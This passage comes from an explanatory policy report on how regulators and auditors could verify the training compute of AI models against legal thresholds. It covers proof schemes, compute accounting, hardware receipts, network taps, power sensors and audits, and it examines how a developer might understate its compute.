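In step 4, the inspector checks 4,605 entries of each large matrix multiplication in a sampled training step, so an error affecting 1% of entries would escape detection with a probability of about 10^-20. Sampling across training steps is much sparser. If the inspector checks 1,000 of 100,000 training steps, a single false one has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

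Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that hidden compute is easier to catch than most other cheating. The weights of a larger model wouldn't match the published hash, and extra steps would send extra messages that the network device would count. The developer couldn't prove that any extra data belonged to the dataset behind its published hash. If the developer used a third more data than it declared, a quarter of the steps would contain undeclared data, so 17 random checks would have a 99% chance of catching it.

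The network device also helps detect the joined-record trick, because the machines would have sent messages during the missing stretch of training too. It can't help if the developer did that training on another cluster.

### What exists and what it would cost

The table gives the authors' figures for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
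| Making the chips' results repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Slowdown measured on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate; a test version slowed training by 1.6–3.3% |
| Proof of one full training step | $14,000 | Estimate: seven hours on 1,024 chips |
| Broad audit of the whole run | $326,000 | Estimate |
| Check of the compute limit only | $15,000–25,000 | Estimate |

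The measurements cover the slowdown during training, but the proofs are only a design, and their costs depend on assumed speeds for software that nobody has built for this purpose. The paper reports that no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. It calls this the riskiest part of the plan and proposes starting with a million parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B has. The open-hardware version of the network device doesn't exist yet, and there is no agreed way to match the messages it detects to the model's calculations.

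They expect a working proof of concept in about 36 months, or around mid-2029. In a later funding request, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, Wang said the most likely failure was finding only secure protocols that cost too much, or affordable ones that attackers can beat.

The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models in one data centre, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Beam. Even a valid proof could omit some of the compute that counts towards the EU's legal total. A developer might prove that pre-training took less than 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and still be over the threshold because of the compute it used to generate private synthetic data.

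The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has published a design for checking AI compute between parties that don't trust each other. Its paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, makes re-running the computation in sealed facilities the tentative first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature. This order seems right, since re-running already works on small models and its cost at full scale is known fairly well.

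### Using these methods on a model that already exists

Most current disputes would be about models whose developers never planned for an inspection.

| Method | What it could establish in a dispute | What the developer must have recorded | Use on an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | The declared data and settings lead to the model, so the operation count uses true inputs | Checkpoints with optimiser state, data in order, code and seeds | Yes, if the records survive, but forgery is easier without earlier hashes |
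| Memorisation tests | The declared data went in when the developer says it did | Checkpoints and data in order | Yes, but they can't reveal extra data |
| Exact replay with rounding logs | The first step at which the trainer's and auditor's results differ | Rounding logs and hashes made during training | No |
| Zero-knowledge step proofs | The run stayed under a FLOP limit | Hashes from before and during training, and the network record | No |

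The Pythia experiment suggests that some older models can still be tested. Pythia's developers hadn't followed the 2023 protocol, but they had published their checkpoints and the exact order of the data, which was enough for the memorisation tests. A commercial developer that kept the same records could hand them over years later. If a developer had deleted its checkpoints, it couldn't use any of the methods in the table, and the dispute would have to be settled using ordinary business records and outside estimates.

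Without hashes recorded during training, a developer under investigation would have months to prepare a false transcript. An inspector could still re-run segments of the training, but matching results would only support the developer's account, not prove it. This evidence would be strongest for a model whose starting weights came from a recorded seed, because the inspector could rule out hidden earlier training.

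A developer training a model near a threshold today could easily remove much of the doubt about how much compute the run used by hashing each checkpoint and the data order during training, and giving the hashes to an independent party. In the scheme that Srivastava and colleagues tested, each hash is 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the model. Shavit recommended in 2023 that responsible companies voluntarily publish hashed transcripts. Neither the European Commission's guidelines nor the American state laws call for them.

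## Proving that no other computation was left out

A genuine training transcript covers one run, but the developer may have done other work for the same model on another cluster. An inspector looking for that work has to examine the chips as well as the run.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that auditors must confirm both that the chips they can see did what the company claims and that no hidden computing happens elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the job almost the same way for agreements between states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

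### Adding up the chip-hours

Researchers call the first half of this task compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

Suppose a developer rents 4,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days and has no other chips. It declares a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

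| Use | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 8.64 million |
| Declared training run, at 40% utilisation | 6.30 million |
| Experiments, checked by sampling | 1.10 million |
| Evaluations and customers' requests, checked by sampling | 0.60 million |
| Confirmed downtime | 0.30 million |
| Unexplained | 0.34 million |

The model is 10^24 FLOP below the EU threshold, and 340,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those hours could have added 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would leave the model under the threshold. The chips would have to reach 83% of their peak speed to cross it, and even the well-tuned early Llama run managed only 47–49%. But an H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, where 41% would be enough. The inspector therefore can't clear the model without knowing which number format the chips could have used in the missing hours.

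A developer could also hide compute inside the declared run. If the chips could have reached 50% utilisation, they would have finished the declared work in about 5.1 million chip-hours. The other 1.2 million would leave room for another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a developer could have achieved on a given workload and cluster as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, an honest developer with a badly tuned run will be harder to clear than one with an efficient run. Reflection's Beam ran at 13% utilisation over its pre-training period, so most of its chip-hours would be open to question.

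### Larger fleets

The amount of unexplained computation grows with the number of chips a developer has, but the threshold stays the same. The table assumes 90 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| H100s | What the whole fleet could do (FLOP) | If 1% is unexplained | If 6% is unexplained | Share of the fleet needed for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 81% |
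| 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 6.5% |
| 500,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 0.65% |

With 50,000 chips, an unexplained 1% of the computation is enough to push the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model over the EU threshold. With 500,000 chips, the same share could hide an entire 10^25 FLOP run. The unexplained computation also grows with the period covered, so each FLOP figure in the table would be about four times larger for a full year.

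Random checks help because the number needed depends on the share of false records the inspector will tolerate, not on the size of the fleet. As with training segments, about 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that no more than 1% of records are false. MIRI's working paper gives a figure of 3,000 checks for 0.1%. For the fleet of 500,000, an inspector would need about 4,600 checks to limit the computation that false records could hide to less than 10^24 FLOP.

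Those checks take little compute only if each record covers a small amount of work. If the registry splits the fleet's work into a million equal records, re-running 4,600 of them takes about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, most of a threshold-sized training run. With ten million records, re-running the same number would take a tenth as much. Sampling also tests only the work in the registry, so it will never select work from a chip that the developer left out.

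### Signed receipts from chips

The registry would be much easier to trust if each chip produced a record of its own work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor that can monitor everything going in and out. The second processor signs statements about the work with a secret key, which the case erases if anyone tries to open it.

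Processors on many chips can combine their statements, so a developer could prove that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. The processors could also certify that nobody has ever trained a model above a threshold on a particular set of chips. A transcript can't support that claim, but the certification would cover only chips with the device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same project, uses FLOP counting across several chips as its worked example.

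None of this would help with a model trained on ordinary H100s. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current chips provide little trustworthy information about their own activity, and that a capable owner can modify them. It proposes giving a chip test calculations and using its timing and memory behaviour to estimate how heavily it is being used. That could show that a chip is busy now, but it can't reconstruct what the chip did in the past.

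### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. In MIRI's design, taps turn the traffic into hashes. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer must load the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. Three separate sets of computers, which the developer, the verifier and a third party each trust, repeat the calculation there. A result leaves the room only if all three sets produce the same one. A developer that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check.

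The design works better for a model answering users than for one in training. When a model is answering users, a tap can enclose a group of a few hundred chips and read the fairly light traffic crossing the group's edge. A training run may spread across a whole cluster, so the taps must either enclose all of it or handle the far heavier traffic between its machines. The design gives little detail on the resource accounting step, which would compare the computation the re-run work needed with what the chips could have done, because the research behind it isn't published yet.

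MIRI also describes a way to test whether supposedly idle chips are idle. An inspector fills their memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A chip that had made room for a hidden job couldn't return the right data in time. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. The engineering firm Amodo Design has so far run only early experiments.

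*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes isolating the chips so that all their traffic passes through a device that records hashes of it, rather than trying to account for every chip-hour. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the developer has to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would have produced something very close to them. The more accurately the permitted work predicts the outputs, the less room is left in the traffic to carry out the results of an undeclared job.

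This approach is appealing because a hidden training run is of little use if its results can't leave. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit form. If the unexplained traffic could carry only 1,000 bits a second, sending them out would take about 50 years. But the limit works only while the isolation lasts, since a developer could wait until the device is removed and then copy the weights. It also reduces the benefit of hidden compute without measuring how much was used, and a legal threshold depends on that amount. The paper ends with a plan for a prototype.

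Zero-knowledge proofs, the fallback for the sealed room, still add a lot of computation. Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply, has an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

### Power sensors

Measuring electricity use is a way to check the registry without relying on the chip's own software. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then testing whether the declared jobs add up to that total.

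*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is one of the few studies in this area with test results. It describes a sensor that measures the current flowing into a chip, and software that compares the pattern with a reference recording of the declared work. In tests on 23.4 hours of recordings, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. However, it can fail without warning if the reference recording is corrupt, which is a serious weakness in a dispute where the developer supplies the reference. The method checks only what kind of work a chip is doing, so an expert would still need the hours and utilisation to calculate a FLOP figure.

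### Cloud providers' logs

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents, and when, for billing. If a developer rents its chips, these records are the best independent evidence of its total capacity, the first figure needed to account for all its computation. They usually contain much less information about what the customer ran.

A developer could split the training of a 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP model between two cloud companies, so that each sees only about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring and argue that cloud providers could realistically collect data that would probably expose it. Someone would still have to compare the two companies' records. The Commission would have to ask the developer to name every supplier, then rely on the suppliers to volunteer their logs. Developers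 that own their data centres have no outside supplier for the Commission to ask.

### Inspections and hidden sites

Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments could do this immediately, and argues that physical access can often stand in for technology that doesn't exist yet. But a visit only establishes the number of chips from that day on. If a model finished training six months earlier, inspectors would need delivery notes and maintenance records to show how many chips were there at the time.

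The hardest part is accounting for chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Satellites reportedly detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, reliably, but may miss smaller ones. A 90-day run on H100s at the higher of the two main legal thresholds, 10^26 FLOP, needs about 45 megawatts and would be hard to hide, but a run at the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, needs less than 5. An ordinary company is unlikely to build a secret data centre to avoid paperwork, but it might easily rent the 3,250 chips for the smaller run through a subsidiary and leave them out of its account of the computation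 it used. Regulators would need invoices to find those chips.

### When the chips did more work than the count

Even a complete account of a developer's computation can lead to the wrong legal conclusion. Suppose a developer declares a training run of just under 10^25 FLOP, but chip receipts or power readings show that its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 or so could be hidden training, or it could be recomputation, which the Commission excludes from the total.

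The size of the gap can help test a developer's claim that recomputation caused it. Even full recomputation adds only a third to the work, which accounts for 1.33 × 10^25 of the total. The developer would have to explain the remaining 1.7 × 10^24 in some other way, such as with failure logs showing steps that it repeated after crashes. The Commission's list doesn't mention repeated steps, though its general rule would seem to exclude them if the first attempt contributed nothing to the model.

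A dishonest developer could use the same explanation to hide extra training. Training on 50% more tokens would also have produced 1.5 × 10^25, with the same chips running for the same hours and drawing about the same power, so compute accounting can't distinguish the two cases. An inspector would have to re-run a few segments and count the operations in each step. Baker and colleagues treat duplicated operations as a separate problem within compute accounting.

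If each figure were ten times larger, California or New York could argue that the model had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and was over the threshold, and the developer would have no written exclusion to cite.

### Logged GPU-hours with an auditor

The most detailed recent proposal needs no new hardware. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to show what share of their compute goes into making models more capable, so that they can agree to limit it. It works as follows:

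1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the dates. Research jobs also carry their owner, code and datasets, and links to any other jobs they started.
2. It converts the hours for different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of a random sample of projects (30, say).
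4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. They recommend putting the disclosures into the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, and later into a channel with real liability, such as financial reports.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They reached this estimate by argument, since nobody has run the system. On the AI Futures Project's blog, they add that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

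An error of 6% would be small enough to distinguish a company spending 64% of its compute on capabilities from one spending 20%, but it is much too large for a threshold case against a big developer. If the error could all be hidden work, 6% of a 500,000-chip fleet over 90 days is 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times the EU threshold of 10^25. The fleet would need to be smaller than about 54,000 H100s for 6% of its compute over the same period to be too little for a whole run of that size. The capabilities research category also doesn't match the legal one, because it includes exploratory experiments, which the Commission excludes.

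The log would be more useful in a dispute than the published percentages. It records whether text generated by one model was used to train another, which the Commission needs to know to count private synthetic data. The links between jobs would let an expert trace everything that fed a particular model, including work on another cluster. An auditor could then look for omissions from that model's history without having to account for the whole company's compute to within a fraction of a percent.

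### What exists and what it would cost a developer

No regulator appears to have used a full compute account to decide a threshold case.

| Evidence | Built and tested so far | What the developer gives up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip receipts | Some chips have basic security features; FLOP receipts are a design | A signed claim, without the details | Years of development, and older chips may need replacing |
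| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telecoms companies use taps; the complete AI system is a design | Hashes, and sampled data inside a sealed room | MIRI aims for weeks or months to install, at under 10% of the hardware's cost |
| Power sensors | One test on 23.4 hours of recordings | Patterns of chip activity | Fitting sensors and recording references |
| Cloud logs | In daily use for billing | Dates and amounts of rented compute | Days, if the cloud company cooperates |
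| Inspections | Possible now | A view of the site and its hardware | Days for a count, longer for cameras |
| Logged GPU-hours with an auditor | A proposal | Access to the code, data and owner behind each job | A new database, then regular reports |

The options that are ready reveal a fair amount to outsiders. The hardware designs will take a long time, in large part because they try to protect secrets almost completely. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December, still describes the technical tools as not ready to deploy.

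### Why most designs are for treaties

MIRI assumes that a government and all its companies work together to cheat, and that the inspectors are another government trying to steal their secrets. Baker and colleagues also plan for states determined to conceal violations, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) analyses how countries could check one another's compliance. Rival states can't subpoena each other's records or fine each other for a false answer, and neither would trust a chip the other had made, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on legal powers or trusted chips.

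A regulator investigating a company has an easier job than an inspector verifying a treaty between countries. The regulator can demand token logs and punish false ones, protect an engineer who reports a missing cluster, and compare the company's account with its suppliers' invoices. It could usually trust Nvidia's hardware too, since a chip maker has little reason to help one customer deceive the Commission. The treaty designs also collect far more evidence than a regulator needs to decide whether a model crossed a compute threshold. MIRI's author, Naci Cankaya, wants evidence that identifies every computation, because a model's FLOP total is little help in judging whether a country is obeying broader rules on AI.

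Timing is a bigger obstacle. A treaty can require taps, sensors and receipts for future training runs, but these can't show how a developer trained an existing model.

One argument from the treaty work does apply here. MIRI argues that a secret cheater stops cheating once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the cost of getting caught, exceeds the gain. Suppose a company with €10 billion in turnover could save €10 million by keeping its model off the systemic-risk list. The maximum EU fine for a false answer would be €300 million, so a 3.3% chance of being fined that much would cancel the gain. If the Commission were likely to impose only €30 million, the chance would have to be 33%. Both probabilities are far below the 95% confidence that treaty inspectors might want, and a few random checks of the job log against cloud invoices might be enough to reach them.

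An unexplained remainder is weak evidence that a company broke the rules. The 340,000 missing hours in the example show that there was room for more computing, but nothing ties those hours to the model, so the reasoning in Zalando shouldn't apply to them. A small remainder is much stronger evidence that the company followed the rules. If a developer's whole fleet had no room for another 10^24 FLOP, its figure of 9 × 10^24 can't be wrong by enough to matter, provided that the rest of the account is true.
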